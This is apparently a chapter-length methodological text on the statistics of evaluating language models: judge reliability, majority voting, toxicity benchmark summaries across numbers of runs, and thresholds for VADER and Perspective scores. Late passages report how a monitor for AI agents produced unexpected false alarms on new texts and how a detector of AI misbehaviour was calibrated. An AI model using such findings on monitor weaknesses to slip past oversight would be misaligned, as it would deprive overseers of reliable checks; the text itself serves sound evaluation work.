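In *Can LLMs Do Rocket Science?* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 20 solutions to a spaceflight problem five times each. The reliability was 0.748 for a single rating and 0.937 for the average of five, as the Spearman-Brown formula predicts. A high coefficient means the scores distinguish these 20 texts from one another. It does not show that any of them is safely on one side of a threshold, and the same scorer would get a lower coefficient on texts that were more alike.

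Reliability also depends heavily on the task. *Rating Roulette* (2025) ran several judges three times on the same material. On a set of chatbot conversations, the most consistent judge, Qwen 3, gave the same verdict in all three runs only 61.3% of the time. On a separate test of summaries, using up to five runs made no significant difference to the measured consistency, as expected, because extra runs do not make a single rating less noisy.

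### Majority votes and shared bias

For yes-or-no labels, researchers usually take a majority vote over several runs instead of an average. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models for post-publication peer review*, tested whether this improves accuracy. They gave eight models four kinds of instructions each, for 32 configurations, and had them judge biomedical articles from their abstracts. The models had to decide whether experts had recommended an article and, in a separate task, predict an expert's rating on a three-level scale. Each configuration judged 100 articles per task ten times, at temperature zero.

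| Majority vote compared with a single run | Recommendation | Three-level rating |
|---|---|---|
| More accurate | 6 | 8 |
| Equally accurate | 16 | 15 |
| Less accurate | 10 | 9 |

The average gain was below 0.3 percentage points on both tasks. Single runs predicted the three-level rating correctly only 28% to 50% of the time, so there was much error to remove, but little of it was random.

If a judge labels a text correctly with probability p on each run, a majority of three independent runs is correct with probability p³ + 3p²(1 − p). When p is 0.7, the vote raises accuracy on that text to 78%. When p is 0.3, it lowers accuracy to 22%. With 11 runs, the figures are 92% and 8%. Voting moves each text's label towards the judge's most common answer, whether or not that answer is right. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) likewise states that a vote's accuracy depends on whether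 repeated answers lean towards the correct one, as well as on how much they vary.

Temperature zero left less random variation for voting to remove, so the gains might be larger at ordinary settings. Wu and colleagues also cite earlier work by Thelwall in which averaging several runs did help a model judge research quality. An average can preserve information that a vote discards. If a text is rated 3 in eight runs and 4 in two, its average is 3.2, but a majority vote gives it a 3, the same as a text rated 3 in all ten.

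The baseball ratings show the limits of averaging. In each of the three runs, GPT-4.1's estimates averaged 0.96 points below the fans' own ratings. The typical size of the error was 1.29 points, so the mean squared error was at least 1.66. Scorer noise contributed about 0.065 of this, so even unlimited runs could have removed only about 4% of the squared error. Hong and colleagues argue that much of the gap is not a mistake by the model, because fans who enjoyed the day often wrote about queues and parking.

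Other studies also show that neither averaging many runs nor high repeatability guarantees agreement with human raters. Hirschenberger and colleagues averaged 50 runs for every photograph, but the averages for readability had a correlation of only 0.29 with the mean of four human raters, compared with an average of 0.45 between each rater and the mean of the other three. In *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment* (2025), four models rated simulated counselling sessions. The reliability of a single run ranged from 0.33 to 0.96 depending on the model and the quality measured, and even highly repeatable scores could be systematically higher than the experts' scores.

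Combining different models can improve ratings even when repeating the same model does not. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) found that combining three models reduced the average deviation from human ratings by 35% for toxicity and 37% for sentiment.

### A new text or a second rating

In a test of a language model, both the texts and the ratings usually vary. Suppose that the model writes n texts for one prompt and the judge rates each of them m times. If σ²_text is the variance between the texts' own average scores and σ²_scorer is the variance between ratings of the same text, then

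variance of the per-prompt mean = σ²_text / n + σ²_scorer / (nm)

Rating more texts reduces both terms, while rating each text more times reduces only the second, as with prompts and runs in a benchmark mean. If the total number of ratings, nm, is fixed, the second term is fixed too, so it is best to rate as many different texts as possible once each. With σ_text = 0.4, σ_scorer = 0.2 and 12 ratings, the standard errors are as follows.

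| Texts | Ratings per text | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1 | 0.13 |
| 6 | 2 | 0.17 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.21 |
| 1 | 12 | 0.40 |

This holds even if the judge is noisier than the model, provided that new texts cost nothing. If producing a text costs c times as much as rating it, the rule that Zhou and colleagues give for prompts and runs carries over, and the best number of ratings per text is about

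m = √(c × σ²_scorer / σ²_text)

A second rating of each text is worthwhile once c exceeds 2σ²_text / σ²_scorer, which is 8 in this example. c could be that large when an AI agent works for an hour on a short report that a judge can rate in seconds, but this is unlikely for a one-paragraph answer. When a moderator is deciding about one existing post, only the scorer's variance matters, because the decision depends on that post's own score. Averaging m ratings of the post reduces this variance to σ²_scorer / m.

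Shaik, Gomes and colleagues (2026), in *Office Comprehension Benchmark*, measured both sources of noise. They had three chatbots each answer 120 questions about office documents three times, and a panel of three judges graded each set of answers three times. The standard deviation between sets of answers was 0.25 to 0.45 percentage points, depending on the chatbot, compared with 0.15 to 0.18 between gradings of the same set. They concluded that collecting new answers was a better use of the budget than grading the same answers more times.

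The nine results for each chatbot are not independent because they come from only three sets of answers. For GPT-5.5 Thinking, treating them as independent would give a standard error of 0.14 points, while the correct calculation from the three sets gives 0.26. By the formula above, grading nine sets of answers once each would have reduced the standard error to about 0.16 with the same number of gradings.

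*CyclicJudge* (2026) extends this reasoning to a panel of judges that differ in severity. The evaluator generates a new text for each rating and assigns the judges in rotation, rather than having every judge rate every text. When each judge rates the same number of texts, their differences from the panel's average cancel out. Picking a judge at random for each text lacks this balance, and can be worse than having every judge rate every text when the judges differ greatly in severity and the texts differ little.

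## Means, rates and maxima in toxicity benchmarks

Suppose a model answers a prompt ten times, and a toxicity scorer gives nine of the answers 0.05 and the other one 0.95. With the usual threshold of 0.5, the prompt passes if the evaluator uses the mean score, which is 0.14, and fails if the evaluator uses the maximum, which is 0.95. The rate of toxic answers is one in ten, and whether that is acceptable depends on the rate the evaluator allows.

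Another prompt gets ten answers that all score 0.45. Its mean is more than three times the first prompt's, but none of its answers reaches the threshold. It is therefore worse than the first prompt by the mean, but better by the highest score or the share of toxic answers.

### Four summaries

Most published toxicity benchmarks report one or more of these figures.

| Summary | Calculation | Question it answers |
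|---|---|---|
| Mean toxicity | Average score of all texts | How high do answers score on average? |
| Toxic fraction | Share of all texts above the threshold | How often does a single answer come out toxic? |
| Toxicity probability | Share of prompts with at least one toxic text in k runs | How many prompts produce something toxic if users ask k times? |
| Expected maximum toxicity | Highest score in k runs of a prompt, averaged over prompts | How high does the worst of k answers score? |

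The toxic fraction suits an operator who knows how much traffic to expect. If 2% of answers are toxic, a million similar requests will produce about 20,000 toxic answers. The toxicity probability and the expected maximum are more useful for a product that shows several answers at once, such as an email program that suggests five replies, because one toxic suggestion is enough to offend. The natural choice of k is then the number of answers the user sees.

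Because Perspective's score is a confidence level, the highest-scoring answer is not always the most harmful one.

Researchers do not use these names consistently. *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models* (2026) defines toxicity probability as an average score, but for Gemma 7B it reports a toxicity probability of 98.41% on toxic prompts and an expected maximum of 0.84. An average score cannot exceed the average of the maxima, so the 98.41% is probably the share of prompts with at least one toxic answer, as in the table above. Readers should check how a benchmark calculated a figure before comparing it with another.

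### RealToxicityPrompts

Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) made the toxicity probability and the expected maximum standard with *RealToxicityPrompts*. They took about 100,000 sentences from web pages that Reddit users had linked to, choosing 25,000 from each quarter of Perspective's scale. They used the first half of each sentence as a prompt. About 22,000 of the prompts were themselves toxic, and about 77,000 were not.

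Each model continued every prompt 25 times, with up to 20 tokens per continuation and nucleus sampling at 0.9. These are the results for three of the five models.

| Model | Expected maximum, non-toxic prompts | Toxicity probability, non-toxic prompts | Expected maximum, toxic prompts | Toxicity probability, toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.78 | 0.90 |
| GPT-2 | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.75 | 0.88 |
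| GPT-3 | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.87 |

The 0.48 for GPT-2 means that almost half of the harmless prompts led to a toxic answer at least once in 25 attempts. The share of all answers that were toxic could still be below 3%.

### Why the number of runs changes the result

*Aya Model* (2024), which describes a multilingual language model, points out that the toxicity probability and the expected maximum rise with k. They rise because another run can add a toxic answer or a higher score but cannot remove one. Broadwater's share of failure-free prompts falls for the same reason. The mean and the toxic fraction do not tend to rise with k.

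If the first prompt in this section has a true toxic rate of 10%, and toxic answers score 0.95 and all others score 0.05, an evaluator can expect these results.

| Runs (k) | Mean | Toxic fraction | Chance of at least one toxic answer | Expected maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.14 | 10% | 10% | 0.14 |
| 5 | 0.14 | 10% | 41% | 0.42 |
| 10 | 0.14 | 10% | 65% | 0.64 |
| 25 | 0.14 | 10% | 93% | 0.89 |
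| 100 | 0.14 | 10% | over 99.9% | 0.95 |

For the same model, the expected maximum toxicity is below the 0.5 threshold over five runs and above it over ten.

Gehman and colleagues saw the same effect when they let GPT-2 write without a prompt. Its expected maximum toxicity rose from 0.44 over 25 texts to 0.65 over 100. All five models tested passed 0.5 within 100 texts, and most needed only 1,000 to pass 0.9.

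More runs also make it more likely that the scorer mislabels at least one text. Suppose it wrongly labels 1% of harmless texts as toxic, independently each time. A model that never wrote anything toxic would then have a toxicity probability of 5% with five runs and 22% with 25.

### Converting between numbers of runs

If every prompt had the same toxic rate p, the toxicity probability for k runs would be

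1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If this equals 0.48 for 25 runs, p ≈ 2.6%. The same model would have a toxicity probability of about 12% with five runs and 93% with 100.

But real prompts have different toxic rates, and the result for 25 runs doesn't show how much they differ. These three invented benchmarks all have a toxicity probability of 48% at 25 runs.

| Toxic rates of the prompts | Toxic fraction | 5 runs | 25 runs | 100 runs |
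|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.6% for every prompt | 2.6% | 12% | 48% | 93% |
| 10% for 52% of prompts, zero for the rest | 5.2% | 21% | 48% | 52% |
| 100% for 48% of prompts, zero for the rest | 48% | 48% | 48% | 48% |

If toxic answers are concentrated on certain prompts, those prompts tend to produce one within the first few runs, and later runs add little. The formula for equal rates therefore gives the lowest possible figure for fewer runs and the highest possible figure for more runs. From the 48% alone, we can conclude only that the five-run figure lies between 12% and 48%, and the 100-run figure between 48% and 93%.

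The toxic fraction helps narrow this range. *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models* used the same GPT-2 model and settings as the original study, and 4.2% of its single continuations were toxic. If every prompt had a 4.2% chance of producing a toxic continuation on each run, about 66% of prompts would produce at least one within 25 runs, but Gehman and colleagues found 48%. This suggests that the toxic continuations were concentrated on some prompts.

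The comparison is rough because Perspective's scores changed between the two studies. The later study also calls its prompts non-toxic but doesn't mention removing the toxic ones. If it used both kinds in their original proportions, 66% should be compared with 57%, which still suggests concentration.

If the 4.2% toxic fraction does apply to the non-toxic prompts, GPT-2's toxicity probability with five runs would be between 12% and 19%. The lower limit comes from the 25-run result. The upper limit comes from the toxic fraction and assumes that toxic answers are spread evenly across prompts, which maximizes the number of prompts with at least one toxic answer.

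### HELM's five runs

*Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022) introduced HELM, a large Stanford benchmark. Ordinary tasks such as answering questions produced very little toxicity, so HELM added RealToxicityPrompts to test for it more closely. HELM uses 1,000 of these prompts and generates five continuations of each.

*On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues, 2023) lists HELM's results for each model. The largest GPT-3 model, davinci, also appears in the original study and looks far less toxic in HELM. The third column below shows the highest toxicity probability at 25 runs consistent with HELM's results, assuming equal rates for all prompts.

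| Prompts | HELM, 5 runs | Upper limit if extended to 25 runs | Original study, 25 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-toxic | 11.7% | 46% | 50% |
| Toxic | 30.5% | 84% | 87% |

The number of runs could explain most of the gap, but probably not all of it. The upper limits are already slightly below the original results, and the true 25-run figures are likely to be lower still. HELM's toxic fraction for davinci on non-toxic prompts was 3.4%. If every prompt had that same rate, the toxicity probability over five runs would be 16%, but it was 11.7%, so these toxic answers also seem to have been concentrated on some prompts.

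Pozzobon and colleagues identify several other differences. HELM's default requests set both top-p and top-k to 1. If a provider gave priority to top-k, its model would in effect use greedy decoding and probably return five nearly identical texts. HELM also uses Perspective's score for the first passage it identifies, whereas the original study used the score for the whole text.

HELM's main toxicity measure is the toxic fraction, which should not depend on the number of runs. But HELM counts identical toxic texts only once while still dividing by all five runs, so five copies of the same toxic answer give a toxic fraction of 20% instead of 100%. More runs usually produce more duplicates, so the toxic fraction can change with the number of runs.

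These problems matter less for comparisons within HELM, where every model gets five runs, but they make it unreliable to compare a HELM figure with a 25-run figure from another paper. Stanford AIMS Lab's *RealToxicityPrompts* page, which republishes individual HELM responses generated at a temperature of 0.9, warns that the two kinds of figures are not directly comparable.

### Ten runs against 25 in the original study

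Gehman and colleagues also compared ways of making GPT-2 less toxic, including further training on non-toxic text and PPLM, which uses a toxicity classifier to steer the model while it writes. PPLM took 14 seconds per text instead of 0.2, so they sampled only ten texts per prompt for it and used 10,000 prompts instead of 100,000. But the caption of their results table lists 25 texts per prompt for every method.

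If the ten-run description is correct, PPLM had an advantage. The ranges below show what its toxicity probability could have been with 25 runs.

| Method | Non-toxic prompts | Toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified GPT-2, 25 runs | 48% | 88% |
| Further training on non-toxic text, 25 runs | 23% | 59% |
| PPLM, 10 runs | 17% | 49% |
| PPLM, possible range for 25 runs | 17% to 37% | 49% to 81% |

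PPLM still does better than unmodified GPT-2 over the whole range. It is unclear whether PPLM does better than further training, because 23% and 59% both fall inside PPLM's ranges. The smaller number of prompts is less of a problem because, if the prompts were chosen at random, it makes the result less precise but does not lower it.

A fair comparison would reduce the other methods to ten runs. If a prompt has m toxic texts among its 25, the chance that ten texts drawn at random include at least one of them is

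1 − C(25 − m, 10) / C(25, 10)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The chance is 40% for one toxic text and 65% for two. Averaging it over all prompts gives the expected ten-run toxicity probability without generating any new text. The expected maximum can be reduced in the same way, by averaging the highest score over random sets of ten. This only works downwards, because ten runs contain no record of what the next 15 would have been.

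### Runs per prompt in later evaluations

Later evaluations have not settled on a number of runs, and even those that kept the original 25 often changed something else.

| Evaluation | Runs per prompt | Scorer | Main summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gehman and colleagues, 2020 | 25 | Perspective | Expected maximum, toxicity probability |
| HELM, 2022 | 5 | Perspective | Toxic fraction |
| *GLM-130B*, 2022 | 25 | Perspective | Mean toxicity |
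| *Whispering Experts*, 2024 | 25 | Another classifier | Toxicity probability |
| *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models*, 2026 | 1 | Perspective | Toxic fraction |

*GLM-130B* (2022), which introduces a Chinese and English model, allowed continuations of up to 128 tokens. Perspective's scores seemed to rise with length, so the evaluation scored only the first complete sentence. *Whispering Experts* (2024), a study of how to reduce toxicity by changing a model's internal activity, kept the 20-token limit but replaced Perspective because its underlying model can change without notice. *aiXamine* (2025), a safety-testing service, reports the share of completions that score below 0.5, which is one minus the toxic fraction, so higher is better.

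A published toxicity figure is hard to interpret without the number of runs, the sampling settings, the length limit and the scorer. If the evaluators also release the score of every text, others can calculate whichever summary they need.

### When no toxic answer appears

A well-behaved model may give no toxic answers at all in a test. If the true toxic rate is p, the chance of seeing none in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest rate that is still compatible with a clean result at 95% confidence:

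p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call the approximation the rule of three. It works because the natural logarithm of 20 is almost exactly 3.

| Clean runs | Highest compatible rate | Rule of three |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 60% |
| 25 | 11.3% | 12% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 0.3% |

These limits are slightly lower than the Clopper-Pearson limits given earlier, such as 52% for five clean runs, because they put the whole 5% risk of error on one side.

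A model that gives no toxic answers in 1,000 runs could still give 3,000 per million requests. An evaluator needs about 30,000 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one instance of a behavior that occurs once in 10,000 answers.

Combining prompts gives a much tighter upper limit on the toxic rate, but only for their average. If 1,000 prompts each have 25 runs with no toxic output, the average toxic rate over those prompts is below 0.012% at 95% confidence. Any one prompt could still have a rate of several per cent, since its 25 runs rule out only rates above 11.3%.

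### Predicting the first unsafe answer

*Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (Davidov, Feldman and colleagues, 2025) measures the risk of a prompt by the number of runs until the first unsafe answer. If runs are independent and each has probability p of giving an unsafe answer, the first one takes 1/p runs on average. The chance that it comes within k runs is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, the same formula as for the toxicity probability.

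The average number of runs needed to produce an unsafe answer can be falsely reassuring. For a prompt with an unsafe rate of 1%, the average is 100 runs, but there is already a 10% chance of an unsafe answer within the first 11.

When a test ends without an unsafe answer, the evaluator knows only that the first one would take more runs than the test included. Medical researchers have the same problem when a trial ends while some patients are still alive, and Davidov and colleagues borrow their methods. They aim to predict a number of runs for each new prompt so that, for 90% of prompts, the first unsafe answer comes no earlier than the predicted run.

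They generate many answers to a set of training prompts and train a model to predict the wait from the wording of the prompt. They then check its predictions on other prompts. Since they can't test every prompt for long enough, they select some at random, favouring those with shorter predicted waits, and give each selected prompt extra weight to represent similar ones they left out. Finally, they adjust the predictions until no more than about 10% are too high.

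The test used about 30 million answers that Llama 3.2 1B generated from RealToxicityPrompts. Each training prompt had 500 answers, and an answer was labelled unsafe if the classifier Detoxify scored it above 0.5. The method came close to the 90% target at every budget tested. The unadjusted predictions were too cautious, and a simpler way of dividing the runs was unreliable at small budgets.

Once trained, the system can assess a new prompt without generating any answers to it. Its 90% guarantee applies across all prompts together, so fewer than 90% of the predictions may hold within a particular group, such as the prompts with the longest predicted waits. The guarantee also requires new prompts to resemble the old ones, and "unsafe" means whatever the classifier labels unsafe.

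### Predicting the worst prompt

When the test prompts are only a small sample of what users will ask, testing is also likely to miss the worst responses. The worst response to 100,000 prompts is likely to be worse than the worst response to 1,000, just as the maximum of 100 runs is likely to be higher than the maximum of 25. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict how much worse the responses will get as the number of prompts grows.

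One method estimates each prompt's probability p of producing the unwanted behaviour and measures how the highest values grow with the number of prompts. It assumes that −ln p for the riskiest prompt shrinks by a constant factor with each tenfold increase in prompts. Suppose the riskiest of 100 prompts has a probability of 0.1% and the riskiest of 1,000 has a probability of 1%, so that −ln p falls by a third, from 6.9 to 4.6. If it keeps falling by a third, the riskiest of 10,000 prompts will have a probability of about 4.6%, and the riskiest of 100,000 about 13%.

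The method fits this relationship to the ten riskiest prompts in the test. For requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances, it used 100 to 1,000 prompts to predict the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000. The predictions were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. They were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the prompts. Underestimates are the more dangerous error because they make a model look safer than it is.

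A tenfold margin of error is wide for a prompt near a threshold, but forecasts with that margin can still distinguish a risk of one in a million from one in a hundred. Jones and colleagues warn that the forecasts depend heavily on which prompts happen to be in the test, because only ten of them determine the result.

In most of their experiments, they also avoided repeated sampling by choosing a specific harmful sentence or keyword and calculating its probability from the model's token probabilities. This can measure a probability of one in a million without a million runs but, like Miller's use of token probabilities, it does not suit scores of long free-form answers. To use the method for toxicity, an evaluator would have to estimate each prompt's rate of toxic answers from repeated runs, and at least ten of the test prompts would have to produce some toxic answers.

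## How the choice of threshold changes what is flagged

A flag depends on the threshold as well as the scores, and evaluators who use the same scorer often choose different thresholds. Two versions of the documentation for the sentiment scorer VADER give thresholds that differ by a factor of ten. For toxicity, the usual threshold is 0.5, but it means something different when applied to one text than to an average over many.

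### How VADER turns words into a score

VADER has a dictionary of about 7,500 words, emoticons and abbreviations, each with a value between −4 and +4 that is the average of ten people's ratings. PyPI's *VADER-Sentiment-Analysis*, a guide that comes with one copy of the software, lists "good" as 1.9, "great" as 3.1, "okay" as 0.9 and "horrible" as −2.5.

The program adds up the values of the listed words in a text and adjusts them for context. Hutto, Klein and colleagues, in *Source code for nltk.sentiment.vader*, set the size of each adjustment. "Very" strengthens the next word by 0.293, and "not" multiplies it by −0.74. "But" halves the values before it and multiplies those after it by 1.5. If the adjusted sum is x, the score is

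x / √(x² + 15)

The only listed word in "The book was good." is "good", so x = 1.9 and the score is 1.9 / √18.61, or 0.4404. In "Today SUX!", the word "sux" contributes −1.5, the capital letters subtract another 0.733 and the exclamation mark subtracts 0.292, so x = −2.525 and the score is −0.5461.

The formula keeps every score between −1 and +1, but it does not divide by the number of words. Longer texts have more words to add up, so they tend to score closer to −1 or +1.

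| Times "good" appears | x | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.9 | 0.44 |
| 2 | 3.8 | 0.70 |
| 5 | 9.5 | 0.93 |
| 10 | 19 | 0.98 |

A long answer with twelve words rated +1.9 and ten rated −1.9 also has x = 3.8, so it scores 0.70, the same as a short answer with two positive words and no negative ones. Huang and colleagues' measure, the share of opinion words that are positive, would give the long answer only +0.09 on VADER's scale. When two models write answers of different lengths, a difference in their VADER scores can therefore come partly from length. Scoring each sentence separately and averaging the results, the method suggested in PyPI's guide for longer texts, reduces this problem. *Addressing the alignment problem in transportation policy making* (2025) instead applies the formula to whole explanations written by language-model agents.

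A text with no listed words has x = 0 and scores exactly zero. Exclamation marks do not change this, because the program adds their weight only to a sum that is already positive or negative. Hashtags do not count either, so "#BAD" is neutral.

### Three cut-offs for the same score

Notes in Hutto and colleagues' code for VADER treat positive scores as positive sentiment and negative scores as negative, which puts the threshold at zero. The guide on PyPI gives +0.05 and −0.05 as typical cut-offs, with scores between them counted as neutral. vaderSentiment's *About the Scoring* page on Read the Docs has almost the same wording but puts the cut-offs at +0.5 and −0.5. An evaluator who reports using VADER's "typical" thresholds could mean either pair.

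Research papers also use different thresholds. *What Do AI Agents Talk About?* (2026), a study of posts on a social network for AI agents, uses ±0.05. Dhamala, Krishna and colleagues (2021) chose ±0.5 for *BOLD*, a benchmark for social bias in generated text, after looking at some texts whose sentiment they already knew.

The cut-offs are far apart when converted back into word values. A score of 0.05 requires x = 0.19, so a single "okay" is enough. A score of 0.5 requires x = √5, or about 2.24, so one "great" is enough but one "good" is not.

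PyPI's guide includes 16 example sentences with their scores, which the cut-offs divide as follows.

| Cut-off | Positive | Neutral | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 13 | 0 | 3 |
| ±0.05 | 13 | 0 | 3 |
| ±0.5 | 9 | 4 | 3 |

The four sentences that become neutral at ±0.5 are "The book was good.", "At least it isn't a horrible book.", "The book was only kind of good." and "Not bad at all". The negative sentences stay negative because they score between −0.55 and −0.74. These examples demonstrate the program's rules and are not typical text, so they do not show that negative flags are unaffected by the cut-off. For example, a sentence whose only word on the program's word list is "sucks" scores −0.36, which is negative with a cut-off of zero or −0.05 but neutral with a cut-off of −0.5.

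Using VADER with a threshold of ±0.5, Dhamala and colleagues classified 76.72% of the texts about actors and actresses as neutral. They also asked crowd workers to label 1,960 of these texts. At this threshold, VADER missed 47% of the texts that the workers labeled negative, and the workers disagreed with 54% of its negative classifications.

VADER did much better on the kind of text it was designed for. *A Multi-Branch Feature Fusion Approach for Health Misinformation Detection and Propagation* (2026) reports that VADER's developers found a correlation of 0.881 with people's ratings of tweets. The rank correlation in *BOLD* was lower, at 0.52, partly because it compared three categories instead of detailed scores. Dhamala and colleagues tested only one pair of cut-offs against the crowd's labels, so their figures don't show whether −0.05 would have been better. That cut-off would have found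 at least as many negative texts, but probably with more false alarms.

### Zero is the middle of the scale, not the usual tone

Zero is a natural threshold only if a score just below it is meaningfully worse than one just above it. Without a neutral band, a threshold of zero puts texts scoring +0.01 and −0.01 in opposite categories, although no reader would notice the difference.

Many models also usually have sentiment scores above zero. *MASCRDM* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) measured sentiment on prompts from *BOLD* and treated averages closer to zero as more neutral. The unmodified Qwen3-8B averaged +0.12 on prompts about branches of engineering, +0.15 on nationalism and +0.26 on Asian Americans. If its average for Asian Americans fell to +0.02, a threshold of zero would not flag the change, and a rule that prefers averages near zero would count it as an improvement.

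The sign of the score can also be wrong. *AIPsy-Affect* (2026) tested VADER on short texts that convey emotions without naming them. The median score was +0.044 for texts about rage, +0.058 for grief and +0.070 for loathing, but −0.450 for amazement. No threshold can correct the order of these medians. With a threshold of zero, the medians for rage, grief and loathing count as positive and the one for amazement as negative. With cut-offs of ±0.05, rage becomes neutral, while grief and loathing stay positive. With ±0.5, all four are neutral, which avoids the wrong labels but no longer separates grief from amazement.

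### When a score lies exactly on the threshold

Because texts without listed words score exactly zero, an evaluator has to decide whether a zero counts as negative. Suppose 25 of a prompt's 100 answers score below zero and 40 score exactly zero. A "below zero" rule flags 25% of the answers, while a "zero or below" rule flags 65%.

Averages are exactly zero less often than single scores, but it still happens when there are few runs. If each answer to a prompt independently has a 60% chance of containing no listed words, the chance that all five answers score zero is 0.6⁵, or about 8%. In a benchmark of 1,000 such prompts, about 78 would average exactly zero, and with a threshold of zero, whether they are flagged would depend on whether a score equal to the threshold counts.

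The choice of threshold also affects human labels. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (Yue, 2026) used 1.25 million news comments, most of them rated by four people, and counted a comment as toxic if at least half of its raters did, so two votes out of four were enough. If each of four raters independently had a 20% chance of calling a comment toxic, this rule would label it toxic 18% of the time, compared with 3% for a rule requiring more than half.

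Pozzobon and colleagues point out that the *RealToxicityPrompts* paper counts a text as toxic at 0.5 or above, while its code requires a score above 0.5. They followed the code to keep their results comparable. But in the paper, Gehman and colleagues define a toxic prompt with "> 0.5" in one section and "≥ 0.5" in another. The choice between the two rules makes little difference if scores have many decimal places and few equal 0.5. It can matter a lot for a judge that rates texts in steps of 0.1, or on a scale from 1 to 5 that the evaluator converts to 0 to 1, because 0.5 is then one of only a few possible scores.

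### Neutral bands, baselines and human labels

One alternative to a single cut-off at the middle of the scale is a neutral band, which keeps trivial differences from changing a text from positive to negative. The band has two edges, but only the lower one matters to someone who flags only negative text. "Neutral" describes a mean that falls inside the band, while "undecided" describes a prompt with too few runs to determine the sign of its mean. For example, a thousand runs can show beyond doubt that a prompt's mean is +0.01, which is neutral, while five runs with a mean of −0.3 may leave the sign undecided.

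An evaluator can compare scores with a baseline, the usual score of some reference text, instead of with zero. If a model averages +0.26 on comparable prompts, the evaluator might flag any prompt whose mean is more than 0.2 lower, a threshold of +0.06. This detects a drop in tone that a threshold of zero would miss. However, any flaw in the baseline carries over to the threshold, and if the evaluator recalculates the baseline for each new version, a drop in scores across all prompts will produce no extra flags. Dhamala and colleagues compared generated texts with the original Wikipedia sentences but warned against treating Wikipedia as a fair baseline, because it has similar biases.

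To relate the threshold to what readers object to, the evaluator collects human labels for a sample of texts, counts the errors at each possible cut-off and weights them by how serious they are. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 labelled texts are truly negative and two cut-offs give these results.

| Cut-off | Negative texts missed | False alarms | Total cost if both errors cost 1 | Total cost if a miss costs 5 |
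|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.05 | 20 | 150 | 170 | 250 |
| −0.5 | 47 | 60 | 107 | 295 |

The cut-off of −0.5 is better if a missed text and a false alarm are equally bad, but −0.05 is better if a missed text is five times as bad.

*Automated item evaluation* (2026) uses a classifier to reject unusable exam questions written by a language model. With the cut-off lowered from 0.5 to 0.25, the classifier caught 90% of the unusable questions but also rejected 58% of the usable ones. The paper argues that this can be worthwhile because writing another question costs much less than having people evaluate one. That argument does not apply to moderation, where the rejected items are posts that people wrote.

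A threshold that works on labelled texts may fail on new ones. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) tested a monitor for AI agents with a threshold that produced no false alarms on 192 harmless replies from each of two models. On new harmless tasks with different wording and source formats, the monitor flagged 7.8% of the first model's replies and 35.9% of the second's. The change in texts explains this better than chance does, since 192 replies without a false alarm would normally rule out a false-alarm rate above about 1.6%. Raising the threshold enough to avoid false alarms on the original replies also reduced the number of real problems detected for the first model from 11 of 19 to one.

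Another option is to set the threshold so that the model flags as many texts as people do. In Yue's data, crowd workers called 7.6% of the comments toxic, while Claude Haiku 5.5 called 22% toxic and Claude Sonnet 5.5 called 27% toxic. Qwen2.5-7B flagged 57% at a probability threshold of 0.5. Flagging only the highest-scoring 7.6% matches the human total, but the model may still flag different comments than people do. Yue found that Haiku's labels still wrongly showed toxicity rising deeper in a conversation, and that choosing the threshold that agreed best with 500 human labels did not fix this either.

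### What 0.5 means on a toxicity scale

A toxicity score is calibrated if it matches the actual frequency of toxic texts, so that, for example, about 70% of texts scoring about 0.7 are toxic. Gehman and colleagues explain that Perspective's developers calibrated its scores with isotonic regression, which adjusts raw scores to match observed frequencies without changing their order. This makes it reasonable to read the score as a probability. According to Perspective's documentation, as quoted in a GitHub discussion, a score of 0.8 means that eight out of ten people would find the comment toxic.

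On this reading, a threshold of 0.5 passes a text that 45% of readers would find abusive. It is the best threshold if a missed toxic text and a false alarm are equally costly. If a false alarm costs a and a miss costs b, the evaluator should flag a text when its probability of being toxic is above

a / (a + b)

This gives a threshold of 0.2 if a miss is four times as bad as a false alarm, and 0.8 if it is the other way round. A reply in the same GitHub discussion suggests starting at 0.7 and says the right value depends on how much of each kind of error one can tolerate.

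The formula needs calibrated scores, and calibration on one kind of text may not carry over to another. Perspective was trained on comments from Wikipedia and news sites. When Gehman and colleagues judged 100 human-written web documents and 100 texts generated by GPT-2, they agreed with Perspective on 88% of the web documents and 80% of the GPT-2 texts.

*Just Ask Jev* (2026) describes a detector of misbehaviour by AI systems whose probabilities were close to the true frequencies when the researchers pooled all the benchmarks. Within a typical benchmark, however, the average probability differed from the true share of cases of misbehaviour by 0.125, because some benchmarks contained far more such cases than others. Choosing a separate threshold for each benchmark raised the median F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, from 0.706 to 0.822. Ten labelled examples were enough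 to reach 0.793. On the benchmarks whose labels the researchers had validated, though, a threshold of 0.5 did just as well as a fitted one.

*SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), a safety test in South-East Asian languages, found that the F1 scores of two specialised safety classifiers, ShieldGemma 9B and LlamaGuard-3 8B, peaked at a threshold of around 0.1. Well-calibrated scores can also have a low best threshold. *Just Ask Jev* notes that the threshold that maximises F1 for calibrated scores is half the best F1, so a classifier with a best F1 of 0.84 should use a threshold of 0.42. By the same rule, a best threshold of 0.1 would mean a best F1 of only 0.2. Unless the two classifiers performed that badly, their scores were too low to be read as probabilities.

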